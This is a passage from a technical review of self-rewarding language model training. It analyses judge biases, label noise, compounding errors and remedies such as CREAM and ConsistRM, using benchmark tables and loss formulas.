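The intervals for Meta-Rewarding and self-rewarding overlap by more than half their width, so the Arena-Hard results do not establish that training the judge helped. They do support an improvement over the fine-tuned starting model, whose interval lies entirely below Meta-Rewarding's. After the third round, self-rewarding scored 28.2% and Meta-Rewarding 27.6%.

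The pattern across subjects resembles that of the Llama 2 experiment. Meta-Rewarding improved 17 of 18 categories of AlpacaEval prompts, but mathematics only slightly.

For the first round, the researchers also tried selecting answer pairs with an outside labeler, Starling-RM-34B, a reward model about four times the size of the policy. The win rate was 24.63%, lower than with the policy's own judgments and slightly lower than before the round. The researchers suspect that this reward model favors long answers. Another method, SPPO, started from the same Llama model and trained it in rounds with a reward model that had learned from human and GPT-4 data. It reached 38.77%, close to Meta-Rewarding's result. A larger labeler, or one with human and GPT-4 training data, thus brought no clear advantage on this benchmark, although SPPO also differs from Meta-Rewarding in other ways.

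### What happened to the judge

If the meta-judge worked as intended, the judge should have become more accurate. The table below shows how often each judge agreed with GPT-4 or with human rankings, counting a tie as half an agreement. The fixed pairs are 170 pairs of answers by the original Llama model on which GPT-4 gave the same verdict whichever answer came first. For the self-chosen pairs, each judge ranked seven answers to a prompt, and GPT-4 then compared that judge's highest-ranked answer with its lowest. The last column uses human rankings from Open Assistant.

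| Judge | GPT-4, fixed pairs | GPT-4, self-chosen pairs | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 55.95% | 55.80% | 62.81% |
| After supervised judge training | 51.48% | 61.66% | 63.20% |
| Meta-Rewarding, round 1 | 56.54% | 60.06% | 57.73% |
| Meta-Rewarding, round 2 | 55.05% | 61.57% | 66.64% |
| Meta-Rewarding, round 3 | 58.63% | 63.43% | 63.35% |
| Meta-Rewarding, round 4 | 57.44% | 64.50% | 62.96% |
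| Self-rewarding, round 2 | 52.67% | 54.89% | 64.14% |
| Self-rewarding, round 3 | 55.65% | 61.13% | 60.23% |
| Self-rewarding, round 4 | 52.97% | 64.44% | 61.48% |

On the fixed pairs, the final Meta-Rewarding judge was only 1.5 points better than the original model. With 170 pairs, the standard error is almost 4 points. Agreement with humans peaked after the second round, the last one with judge training, then fell back to about its starting level. The researchers attribute this decline to a growing difference between the model's own answers, which it was trained on, and the human-written answers in the test.

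The self-chosen pairs show the most improvement, and they most closely match how the judge selects training pairs. After two rounds, Meta-Rewarding led self-rewarding by 6.7 points on these pairs. By the fourth round, the two were practically equal, even though the self-rewarding judge had not trained on any judgment pairs. Perhaps training on answers also improved its judging, as Yuan and colleagues had suggested.

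These figures also make it hard to attribute the better policy to the better judge. Each round's model labels the pairs for the next round. The judges differed most after the second round, so Meta-Rewarding should have gained more than self-rewarding in the third. Instead, it gained 2.8 points on AlpacaEval, while self-rewarding gained 4.5 with the apparently weaker judge. After the third round, the judges were only 2.3 points apart, yet the policies diverged sharply in the fourth. Agreement with GPT-4 may not measure the part of judging that matters, or much of the variation between rounds may be noise. The judge may also have come to share biases with GPT-4 Turbo, which grades AlpacaEval 2.

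Meanwhile, the meta-judge had developed strong biases. The table shows how often it preferred the judgment that gave the higher score and how often it preferred the one in first position.

| Meta-judge's preference | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher score over lower score | 63.04% | 97.68% |
| First position, both judgments giving the same score | 47.79% | 87.75% |
| First position, judgments giving different scores | 41.12% | 56.18% |

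A meta-judge that almost always picks the judgment with the higher score is no longer evaluating the reasons in the judgments. The loop may have produced this preference. In the first round, the winning judgments already tended to give higher scores, and DPO made such judgments more likely. The same parameters then served as the meta-judge in the second round. The position weights could not correct the bias, because a judgment's score is the same in either position. When two judgments gave the same score, the meta-judge usually picked the first in both orders, so the results canceled out. The judgment pairs in the second round must therefore have trained the judge mainly to give higher scores.

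The judge's average score for a fixed set of answers rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 over the two rounds. DPO uses only the order of the scores, so a general rise would be harmless if the scale had no upper limit. But the scale stops at 5, so the range left for above-average answers shrank from 0.9 points to less than 0.3. The model partly offset this by giving fractional scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although the rubric calls for whole points.

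The researchers say this saturation made the judge less able to distinguish between answers. Their accuracy figures don't show an immediate loss, since agreement with humans was highest just after the second round. The loss may have come later, as the policy's answers improved and more of them approached the maximum score.

They suggest a more detailed scoring system or comparisons between answers as remedies, and later methods have used comparisons. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that Tournament-GRPO and ArenaRL compare several answers to the same prompt and convert the results into rewards. This avoids a fixed upper limit on the score, but a biased judge can still prefer the wrong answer in each comparison.

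### Labels that remember earlier verdicts

In Meta-Rewarding, a bias could grow quickly because each round relied only on the current model. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) slows this growth by also counting the judge's earlier verdicts. The judge is a generative reward model, which writes a critique of two answers before choosing one. It trains by reinforcement learning on its own labels.

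For each pair, the judge writes eight critiques with verdicts. A verdict for the first answer counts as $-1$ and a verdict for the second as $+1$. The new label is

$$\hat{v} = \mathrm{sgn}\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} v_j + \bar{m}\Big)$$

where $K$ is the number of verdicts, $v_j$ is one of them, $\bar{m}$ is the average of all the labels that this pair received earlier in training, and $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the sign.

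Suppose five verdicts favor the first answer and three favor the second, for an average of $-0.25$. The pair's earlier labels were $+1$, $+1$, $+1$ and $-1$, for an average of $0.5$. The sum is $0.25$, so the new label favors the second answer, even though most of the current verdicts favor the first. The three verdicts that match the label get a reward of $1$, and the other five get $-1$. If the two averages cancel exactly, the pair produces no reward.

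A smaller reward of 0.1 goes to critiques that match the label and are among the most similar in meaning to the judge's other critiques of the same pair. An embedding model, which converts texts into lists of numbers, measures the similarity. The idea is that reasons that recur across critiques are more reliable than those that appear only once.

Liang and colleagues tested the method on five benchmarks for judges. One of them, *JudgeBench*, counts a verdict only if it is correct in both orders of the two responses being compared. The table shows average scores for two open models from 2025.

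| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 70.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on human labels | 69.8 | 72.5 |
| Majority vote of the current judge | 69.5 | 71.7 |
| ConsistRM | 71.0 | 73.5 |

The advantage over human labels was 1.2 points for the smaller model, 1.0 for the larger, and 1.3 and 1.6 for two other models. The memory was the most important component. Without it, Qwen3-8B's score fell to 70.4, slightly below that of the untrained model. Removing the current verdicts lowered the score by only 1.2 points, and removing the critique reward lowered it by only 1.3. The accuracy of the labels, measured against human preferences, rose from 80.25% to 91.5% during training.

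ConsistRM also reduced position bias, which had disrupted the meta-judge. When Liang and colleagues required correct verdicts in both orders of the responses on two of the benchmarks, Qwen3-4B scored 59.9 before training, 61.3 after training on human labels and 65.2 after ConsistRM.

The choice of internal signal also matters. When the researchers replaced critique similarity with the judge's confidence in the words it generated, Qwen3-4B's average on the same two benchmarks fell from 68.2 to about 65.4. They believe the judge learned to sound confident whether or not it was right. Something similar happened with the meta-judge, where high scores, which were easy to produce, displaced the quality they were supposed to indicate.

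The method relies on human labels more than its description suggests. Liang and colleagues started with a dataset of human preferences and removed every pair on which all eight verdicts matched the human label. The human labels therefore helped select the pairs that the judge trained on, although they never served as rewards. Memory also cannot correct an error that was there from the start. If the original judge consistently favors longer answers, its early labels will preserve that bias.

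The experiment trained only a judge and tested it on pairs from existing benchmarks. In a self-rewarding loop, the judge has to score answers from a policy that is being trained to get higher scores from it. It is unclear whether recalling earlier verdicts would help there, especially since an updated policy writes new answers that have no earlier labels.

### Correcting the critic on tasks with known answers

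A developer can also correct a self-trained judge during training by using the results of automatic checks on tasks such as mathematics and code. The Chinese company Moonshot AI did this with Kimi K2, an open model from July 2025. On its Kimi website, the company describes a reinforcement learning system in which the model acts as its own critic on tasks that no program can check, such as writing a research report.

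K2's critic first learned to judge during supervised fine-tuning, using a mix of public and in-house preference data. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes several answers to an open-ended prompt, and the critic ranks them by comparing them in pairs against rubrics. Some rubrics describe general qualities, such as clarity and a natural conversational tone. Human annotators wrote others for particular kinds of instructions.

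At the same time, the policy works on tasks with checkable results. Moonshot keeps updating the critic using the policy's latest answers to these tasks and the results of the checks. The critic changes with the policy, as in Meta-Rewarding, but some of its training signal comes from outside the model. If the critic began to approve every answer to a math problem, the checks would expose the mistake.

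This correction helps on open-ended tasks only if better judgment about mathematics and code carries over to them. Moonshot expects it to, which is plausible for skills that both kinds of task require, such as noticing a contradiction, but less so for tone or tact. K2 did well on open-ended tests when it came out, winning 85.0% of comparisons on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard 2.0 and ranking fifth overall on Chatbot Arena on July 17, 2025, from more than 3,000 votes. These results reflect the whole model and its training, so isolating the effect of updating the critic would require a comparison with a frozen critic.

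Moonshot also used the rubrics to block shortcuts. Two rules forbid opening an answer by praising the user or the question, and explaining why the answer is good, both of which an unrestricted critic might reward. Moonshot acknowledges that the critic may favor confident answers to questions that have no certain answer, because the rules also discourage disclaimers and hedging, and another rubric rewards a single clear answer. Checks on mathematics would not reveal this bias, since the model can usually state a correct solution with confidence. For the later Kimi K2.5, Moonshot used several alternative rubrics for different tasks so that the policy could not adapt to just one.

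*Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) gives more direct evidence that judging needs its own training signal. One model solves problems and critiques each step as it goes. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers and proper formatting, it approved 93.9% of the correct steps but caught only 31.6% of the wrong ones, a leniency much like that of the Llama judge with its scores above 4.7. With an added reward for the critiques, it caught 57.3% of the wrong steps. GPT-5-mini labeled which steps were wrong, and in a separate check its judgments matched known final answers about 90% of the time.

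The better critiques did not lead to a better policy. When the researchers used critiques of single steps as additional rewards, they found no robust gains, though they tried only one way of doing so. Zhang and colleagues had improved their policies in mathematics with single-step comparisons. The format may explain the difference, since comparing two possible next steps always produces a winner, while a judge that approves most steps gives the policy little to learn from.

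Other researchers now train the grading criteria as well. In Meta-Rewarding and K2, people wrote the rubrics, and the judge could only apply them more or less accurately. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* lists several methods from 2026 in which a model learns to write the rubrics. EvoRubrics trains this rubric writer together with the policy, while Rubric ARM and RUBRIC ARROW alternate between training the rubric writer and training the judge that applies its rubrics. This could produce criteria that keep distinguishing between answers as the policy improves. But the criteria are no longer fixed as they were in the earlier loops, and a model that influences its own criteria could drift toward ones that are easy to meet.

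## Why later rounds bring less or do harm

In the Llama 2 70B experiment, every self-labeled round raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate. Smaller models have done worse. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama 2 7B on its own preferences, and the model's average accuracy on five tests fell from 49.35% to 48.00% after the first round and to 40.08% after the second.

The preference pairs may explain this decline. The judge may have to choose between two equally good answers, and training then treats its arbitrary choice as certain. As the policy improves, its best and worst answers may also become so similar that it can learn little from comparing them. Scores bunching at the top of a five-point scale cannot explain the decline, because these runs used scores with no upper limit.

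### Self-rewarding in smaller models

Wang and colleagues used versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3 with about 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each original model, $M_0$, on about 3,400 Open Assistant examples to produce $M_1$. For the self-labeled rounds, they collected about 21,000 prompts from Open Assistant and the training sets of the five tests, without the answers. Three of the tests cover science, one social situations, and one, GSM8K, school mathematics.

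Each round builds preference pairs as in the Llama 2 70B experiment, here from the best and worst of five answers to a prompt. The score is DPO's implicit reward:

$$r_t(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_t(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the current policy and $\pi_0$ is $M_0$. An answer scores highly if training so far has made it more likely.

The researchers chose this score because models of this size judge poorly when prompted with a rubric. With prompted judging, Llama-3's average fell from 80.24% to 77.62% and then 77.17%. With the implicit reward, it rose to 80.99% and then slipped to 80.71%. The decline in Llama-2 therefore does not show how it would have performed with a well-trained rubric judge. The larger, 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 also declined, from 55.41% to 54.88% and then 49.33%.

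### Arbitrary choices treated as certain

Suppose two answers are equally good, but by chance the first scores 0.1 points higher. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this lead means the first answer is preferred only 52.5% of the time. Ordinary DPO still uses the label "first answer chosen", just as it would if the lead were 5 points. The loss keeps falling as the policy widens the gap between the two answers, so training turns a slight, accidental preference into a strong one.

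With the implicit reward, the preferred label always goes to the answer that the policy already favors relative to $M_0$, which is the choice that makes the DPO loss smallest. Wang and colleagues prove that alternating between this labeling and training makes the loss converge, provided that each training step finds the minimum. The proof does not depend on whether the labels are correct, so a developer could see the loss steadily improve while the answers got worse.

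### Softening the labels

Wang and colleagues' method, CREAM, estimates how reliable the labels are by ranking the same five answers twice, once with the current model's scores and once with the previous model's. It uses Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings agree. Tau is the number of answer pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs, which is ten for five answers. It ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

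Suppose the current model ranks the answers A, B, C, D, E and the previous one ranks them D, C, A, E, B. Four pairs are in the same order and six are reversed, so tau is −0.2. The researchers average tau over all prompts and convert it to a consistency rate:

$$C = \frac{1+\tau}{2}$$

This rate is the share of answer pairs that the two models put in the same order. For plain self-rewarding with Llama-3, the rankings of $M_1$ and $M_2$ had an average tau of −0.22, so the rate was $(1-0.22)/2 = 0.39$, below the 0.5 expected from random rankings. The two models chose the same best and worst answers on 3% of prompts, compared with 5% expected by chance. With CREAM, the rate was 0.73, and the models chose the same best and worst answers on 19% of prompts.

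The consistency rate then replaces the certain label in the loss for each pair:

$$\ell = -\big[C\log\sigma(\Delta) + (1-C)\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big], \qquad \Delta = \beta\big[h_\theta(x,y^{+}) - h_\theta(x,y^{-})\big]$$

$h_\theta$ and $\beta$ are the same as in the ordinary DPO loss. The formula is the same as for the soft labels that PaLM 2 supplied to a reward model, except that one value of $C$ applies to every pair in the round. At $C = 0.92$, the loss is lowest when $\Delta$ is about 2.44, and widening the gap further raises the loss.

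When the rate falls below 0.5, the loss does more than soften the original label: it gives the reversed label more weight. This happened in CREAM's first round with Llama-3, where the average rate was 0.39. The theory behind the method doesn't support such a reversal, because the exact weight on the original label is $(1+\lambda)/(1+2\lambda)$, where $\lambda = (1-\tau)/2$, and it never falls below 0.5. CREAM approximates this weight as $1-\lambda$, which is accurate only when $\lambda$ is small. At a rate of 0.39, $\tau$ is −0.22 and the exact weight would be about 0.73.

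The first rate may also be low partly because of how the researchers calculated it. $M_0$'s implicit reward relative to itself is always zero, so they ranked its answers by plain log-probability. In the first round, they therefore compared a ranking by how much more likely each answer had become with a ranking by how likely it had been at the start, and the two could easily differ even if both models judged well.

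Wang and colleagues consider a rate of 0.39 acceptable because only a rate of zero would completely reverse the labels. In that round, CREAM reached 81.72%, slightly more than plain self-rewarding. If a policy can learn as much from labels that lean toward the opposite preferences, the original labels probably contained little useful information.

### How much the softening helped

The table shows average accuracy on the five tests. For the external judge, the researchers replaced the policy's own scores with those of InternLM2, a separate reward model, and used the tests' correct answers to make the labels more accurate.

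| Model and labels | $M_1$ | $M_2$ | $M_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, plain self-rewarding | 49.35% | 48.00% | 40.08% |
| Llama-2, CREAM | 49.35% | 48.83% | 50.51% |
| Llama-2, external judge | 49.35% | 58.86% | 59.35% |
| Llama-3, plain self-rewarding | 80.24% | 80.99% | 80.71% |
| Llama-3, CREAM | 80.24% | 81.72% | 83.37% |
| Llama-3, external judge | 80.24% | 83.09% | 82.12% |

CREAM kept Llama-2 from collapsing, but the model ended only 1.2 points above its starting level. Llama-3 gained 3.1 points, and the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 rose from 55.41% to 57.46%.

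With $C$ set by hand instead of by comparing rankings, Llama-2 still reached 49.95% and Llama-3 reached 81.29%. Comparing rankings adds about half a point for Llama-2 and 2.1 points for Llama-3, so less certain labels account for almost all of Llama-2's recovery.

Reducing the strength of training helped, but much less than CREAM did. With the ordinary DPO loss multiplied by 0.25, Llama-3 ended at 81.32%, compared with 80.71% for plain self-rewarding. Some of the damage may therefore come from training too hard on poor labels.

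Giving every prompt its own rate produced 82.24%, about a point less than using the average rate for all of them. If tied answers are the main problem, softening the labels of exactly those prompts where the two rankings disagree should work best. The researchers attribute the lower result to noise in a rate based on only five answers. That is plausible, but it leaves the experiments supporting softening labels in general more strongly than detecting ties.

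A consistent judge can also be inaccurate. One that always prefers the longer answer is perfectly consistent, so CREAM would treat its labels as almost certain. Even with CREAM, the models ranked no more than about 70% of pairs correctly in tests of their judging. When Wang and colleagues calculated the consistency rate by comparing the policy's rankings with the external judge's, Llama-2's average after one round rose from 48.83% to 50.16%, while Llama-3's stayed almost the same at 81.58%. The previous model may therefore be a good enough check only when it already judges fairly well.

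### Longer runs

Two rounds are too few to tell a temporary dip from a lasting decline, so the researchers continued the Llama-3 runs to a sixth model.

| Method | $M_1$ | $M_2$ | $M_3$ | $M_4$ | $M_5$ | $M_6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-rewarding | 80.24% | 80.99% | 80.71% | 79.32% | 75.55% | 68.59% |
| CREAM | 80.24% | 81.72% | 83.37% | 83.65% | 83.08% | 82.73% |

The plain method's losses grew from 0.3 points to 1.4, 3.8 and 7.0. A developer who stopped after $M_3$ would have seen only a small setback and could have missed the larger losses that followed. This pattern fits errors that compound from round to round, since constant harm per round would have produced a steadier decline.

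CREAM prevented the collapse, but it did not keep improving either. Its average peaked at $M_4$ and then fell by almost a point over two rounds, while the consistency rate fell from a peak of 0.92 to 0.81 by the end.

Repeated prompts may also have made overfitting worse for both methods in the longer runs. Each round used about 9,600 prompts, or about 48,000 over five rounds, but the researchers had collected only 21,000. Unless they added more, later rounds must have reused earlier prompts.

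### Better labels and a changing judge

The external judge raised Llama-2 from 49.35% to 59.35% using answers that Llama-2 itself had written. The main obstacle for this model was therefore poor labels, because it could produce answers worth learning from but lacked a judge that could pick them out.

Self-judging is not the only cause of decline, because Llama-3's average also fell under the external judge, from 83.09% to 82.12%. Almost all of this loss came from GSM8K, where accuracy fell from 80.82% to 76.04%. The external judge's labels took the correct answers into account, so they were probably not much worse in the second round than in the first, and repeated DPO training may itself have done some harm. Wang and colleagues note that in earlier experiments DPO often lowered the probability of both the preferred and the rejected answer while widening the gap between them. This could hurt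 a model that already solves most of the problems.

The external judge's labels were more accurate than those of the policy's own judge, and the external judge did not change between rounds. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, separated the effects of these two differences. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer safety-related questions and used GPT-5 as the standard for both its answers and its verdicts on them. At the start, the model's verdicts matched GPT-5's 84.8% of the time. Three ordinary rounds raised the quality of its answers from 89.9% to 92.2%.

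The researchers then introduced errors by reversing a fixed share of the correct verdicts. When initial agreement was 80.6%, quality still rose by 0.3 points over three rounds, but at 72.1% it fell by 13.3 points. To find out how the harm built up, they repeated the experiment with a judge that stayed frozen after the first update. The table shows how much further quality fell between that update and the end of the third round.

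| Initial agreement with GPT-5 | Judge changes with the policy | Frozen judge |
|---|---|---|
| 72.1% | 12.8 points | 0.1 points |
| 17.0% | 48.8 points | 6.0 points |

At 72.1% agreement, the first update lowered the score by only about half a point. Nearly all the harm came later, after training on wrong labels had changed the judge that supplied the next ones. The calculation that many weak labels average out to a useful signal assumes that the labeler's errors are independent. In a self-rewarding loop, errors in one round influence the errors in the next, so more rounds can make them worse.

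The same thing can happen without artificial errors. Llama-3.2-3B started one such run with 71.8% agreement, and the quality of its answers fell from 88.6% to 45.4% in three rounds. Three stronger models with 4 to 8 billion parameters held steady or improved. This resembles the difference between Llama-2 and Llama-3 in the CREAM experiments. However, Zhu and colleagues stress that the level of agreement at which a loop starts to fail depends on the model and the task.

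Their remedy limits how much training the policy can change the judge. They take 16 of the model's own answers and calculate which changes to the parameters would shift its verdicts on them. During training, they remove part of each update that points in those directions:

$$\hat{g} = g - \alpha\, QQ^{\top} g$$

Here $g$ is the DPO gradient, $QQ^{\top}g$ is the part of it that would shift the verdicts, and $\alpha$ is the share of that part to remove, set to 0.5. The policy can still learn freely in all other directions. With this change, Llama-3.2-3B ended at 84.4% instead of 45.4%, which is still worse than with no self-rewarding at all. The three stronger models ended within 0.3 points of their results without the change.

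Errors do not have to grow from round to round. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* proves that, when the reward is an answer's log-probability under the current policy, the influence of a poor starting model shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. The proof requires the most likely answer to lead the next most likely one by at least a fixed margin, on every prompt and in every round. Near-ties make this margin very small, which weakens the guarantee. The result also concerns how consistently the model favors its own most likely answer, which may be wrong.

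### When chosen and rejected answers grow alike

A pair can also lose its value when the label is right. The gradient of the DPO loss for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = -\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)\,\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^{+}\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^{-}\mid x)\Big]$$

with $\Delta$ defined as before. The factor $1-\sigma(\Delta)$ always lies between 0 and 1. If the reference model is the policy from the start of the round, this factor begins at 0.5 for every pair, however similar the two answers are. The expression in brackets determines the direction of the update. Its first term makes the chosen answer more likely and its second makes the rejected answer less likely.

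If the answers are nearly the same, these terms nearly cancel. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens. If two 200-token answers share their first 190 tokens, each shared token follows the same text in both, so its contributions cancel and only the last ten tokens of each answer contribute to the update. The terms for paraphrases do not cancel exactly, but they can still pull the parameters in similar directions.

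*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, from August 2025, generalizes this point with a bound:

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^{+}\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^{-}\mid x)\big\| \le B\,\|e^{+} - e^{-}\|$$

Here $e^{+}$ and $e^{-}$ are the model's internal representations of the two answers, which are long lists of numbers, and $B$ is a finite constant that depends on the pair. If $B$ does not grow as the representations approach each other, the difference between the gradients must shrink toward zero. The proof assumes that every answer has its own representation and that the gradient changes smoothly with it, which is an idealization for text. There is also no estimate of $B$, so we cannot tell from the bound how similar two answers must be before learning slows.

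The researchers measured the narrowing in Llama-3.1-8B over four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. The average gap between GPT-4o-mini's scores for the chosen and rejected answers shrank to about a ninth of its initial size, and the answers' internal representations became more similar. The researchers attribute this to preference training, which tends to make a model's answers less varied. Similar answers are also harder to judge, so this process can produce more of the ties that lead to arbitrary labels.

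A vanishing gradient would leave the policy roughly where it is, so it explains a plateau better than a collapse. But common optimizers such as Adam rescale each update according to the size of recent gradients, so weak gradients may still lead to steps of normal size, with noise making up more of each step.

In this experiment, improvement continued despite the narrowing. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 2.4 points in the fourth round, and accuracy on GSM8K went from 53.0% to 55.0% over the whole run. The contrast with the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 may be due to better judging. The Llama-3.1 judge used a written rubric and was trained on 1,871 assessments by GPT-4o, which the researchers kept only if GPT-4o's ranking of the answers matched existing ratings.

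### Rejected answers from the first model

To keep the two sides of a pair apart, the temporal method takes rejected answers from an old model and chosen answers from a provisional new one. Each round uses 5,000 prompts and has two stages:

1. The current policy and the first fine-tuned model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current policy scores all fourteen. Its own best answer becomes the chosen one, and the lowest-scoring of the fourteen becomes the rejected one. DPO on these pairs produces a provisional next model.
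2. The provisional model writes seven more answers, which the current policy scores. If the best of them beats the chosen answer, it takes that answer's place. The rejected answer stays the same. DPO then starts again from the current policy and trains it on the improved pairs.

Because each round needs two DPO trainings, the researchers compared two rounds of their method with four rounds of plain self-rewarding. Both use four trainings, but the amount of writing and judging differs. At 21 answers per prompt, two rounds of their method require 210,000 answers, while four plain rounds require 140,000, assuming seven answers per prompt.

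The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, graded by GPT-4o. In the variant with old rejected answers only, the researchers left out the provisional model and ran four rounds.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 8.7% | 6.0% | 6.3% |
| Plain self-rewarding, round 1 | 13.3% | 11.0% | 6.7% |
| Plain self-rewarding, round 2 | 17.0% | 15.7% | 7.7% |
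| Plain self-rewarding, round 3 | 17.5% | 17.1% | 9.4% |
| Plain self-rewarding, round 4 | 19.9% | 19.7% | 8.8% |
| Old rejected answers only, round 4 | 25.7% | 29.1% | 13.4% |
| Full temporal method, round 1 | 20.5% | 19.1% | 11.3% |
| Full temporal method, round 2 | 27.9% | 29.4% | 14.6% |

The old rejected answers added 5.8 points to the length-controlled win rate after four rounds, and the provisional model added another 2.2. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit from the simpler variant, which uses only the old rejected answers and needs just one DPO training run per round.

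These gains could also come from more accurate labels, since a bad answer from an old model is easier to recognize, so they do not prove that vanishing gradients were the problem. Choosing the worst of fourteen answers instead of seven further widens the gap between chosen and rejected answers. One could separate the explanations by having an accurate external judge label both kinds of pairs. If old rejected answers still helped as much, the size of the gap would matter apart from its effect on label accuracy.

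The researchers came close to this test by repeating both methods with a separate judge model, Auto-J. With the 13-billion-parameter version of Auto-J, the raw win rate reached 28.9% for plain self-rewarding and 35.4% for the temporal method, so the temporal method kept its advantage. But Auto-J also makes labeling errors, and length may have distorted these results. In the temporal method's second round with this judge, the raw win rate rose from 31.3% to 35.4%, while the length-controlled rate fell from 26.6% to 19.9%. As with Llama-3 in the CREAM experiments, using an outside judge did not ensure that another round would help.

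The benefit also varied with the model. Qwen2.5-7B gained 12.5 points over plain self-rewarding on the length-controlled measure, and Llama-3.1-70B gained 3.1. Llama-3.2-3B hardly improved under either method, going from 3.0% to about 3.4%. The researchers say their method works only if plain self-rewarding produces at least some improvement.

The chosen answers can keep improving when only the rejected answers are fixed. SPIN instead always uses a reference answer from the dataset as the chosen one and the policy's own answer as the rejected one, which limits how good the policy's examples can be. In the same study, SPIN's length-controlled win rate after four rounds was 8.9%, almost the same as the starting model's 8.7%.

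*DRIFT* (2025) applies the same idea to real conversations. The rejected answers are ones that left users dissatisfied, and the chosen answers are new samples from the current policy. The rejected answers cannot improve along with the policy, so the contrast between chosen and rejected should last longer. However, the method depends on human reactions, which the self-rewarding loop was meant to make unnecessary.

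## Using agreement among a model's own answers as the label

When a problem has one definite answer, a model can label its own solutions without writing a judgment. It solves the problem several times, a program extracts the final answers, and the most common one is treated as correct. The model is then either trained to prefer a solution with the most common answer over one with a rare answer, or rewarded for every solution that gives the most common answer.

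Labeling by agreement suits reasoning tasks, where rubric-based self-judging brought only small gains. Correct solutions all end in the same answer, while mistakes often lead to different ones, so agreement is a sign of correctness. *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (Prasad, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) measured how well an answer's share of the votes predicted whether it was right. The score was 0.80 for GSM8K and 0.68 for MATH, a set of competition problems, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relation. Drift is also easier to detect in reasoning tasks than in summaries or advice, because researchers can hide the known answers during training and use them afterwards to check whether the model has become more accurate or only more uniform.

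### What a vote adds

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the chance that the majority is right, which for an odd number of samples $N$ is

$$P = \sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N} \binom{N}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{N-k}$$

where $k$ is the number of correct samples and $\binom{N}{k}$ counts the ways to get that number. With five samples and $p = 0.6$, the chances of three, four and five correct samples are 34.6%, 25.9% and 7.8%, so the majority is right 68% of the time. With $p = 0.4$, it is right only 32% of the time. Voting strengthens whichever answer the model already favors, and more samples strengthen it further. With 25 samples, the two figures are 85% and 15%.

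Training on the votes repeats this effect. As a simplification, suppose each round makes a single sample as reliable as the previous round's five-sample vote.

| Chance that one sample is right | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model favors the right answer | 60% | 68% | 81% | 95% | 99.9% |
| Model favors the wrong answer | 40% | 32% | 19% | 5% | 0.1% |

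*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that when a model is rewarded for matching the majority of its own answers, the probability of the answer it initially favored goes to 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two causes of wrong labels. The first is that the most common answer in a small sample may, by chance, differ from the model's most likely answer. When there are two possible answers, this error shrinks exponentially as the number of samples grows. The second is that the model's most likely answer is wrong, which more samples do not fix. If each sample has a 40% chance of being correct ($p = 0.4$), a five-sample vote is right 32% of the time, and only because the correct answer sometimes wins the vote by chance.

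Voting is more useful on most mathematics problems than the two-answer case suggests, because they have many possible answers. A correct answer with 30% of the samples wins if no wrong answer has more. However, *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that on hard problems the most common answer may come from a systematic mistake.

### Preference pairs weighted by votes

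Prasad and colleagues, including several researchers behind the original self-rewarding method, published their version in November 2024. They started from the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 base model. For each problem, the model wrote eight solutions. A solution with the most common answer became the chosen one, and a solution with the least common answer became the rejected one. In the first round, the researchers dropped problems where fewer than half the solutions gave the most common answer.

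The loss gives more weight to pairs with a clearer vote:

$$\ell = -w\,\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(x,y^{+}) - h_\theta(x,y^{-})]\big) - \frac{\alpha w}{|y^{+}|}\log\pi_\theta(y^{+}\mid x), \qquad w = \frac{V(y^{+})-V(y^{-})}{K}$$

Here $V$ is the number of votes for a solution's answer, $K$ is the number of solutions and $|y^{+}|$ is the length of the chosen solution. The first term is the DPO loss, and the second, scaled by $\alpha$, makes the chosen solution itself more likely. If eight solutions give the answer 12 five times, 15 twice and 10 once, the weight is $(5-1)/8 = 0.5$. A tie has a weight of zero. A low weight makes each push smaller but does not limit how far apart training should push the two solutions, whereas the softened labels in CREAM, which compare successive models, do set a limit.

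Llama-3-8B-Instruct also wrote new problems. It did not have to solve them correctly, because the vote filtered out problems on which the policy's solutions disagreed too much.

The table compares the accuracy of this method and three others, with one solution per problem. One took its labels from ArmoRM, a separate reward model with 8 billion parameters. Another fine-tuned the policy on majority solutions without rejected ones. The third, supervised method used the known answers to choose its pairs.

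| Source of the training signal | GSM8K, round 1 | GSM8K, round 2 | MATH, round 1 | MATH, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no training | 41.2% | 41.2% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
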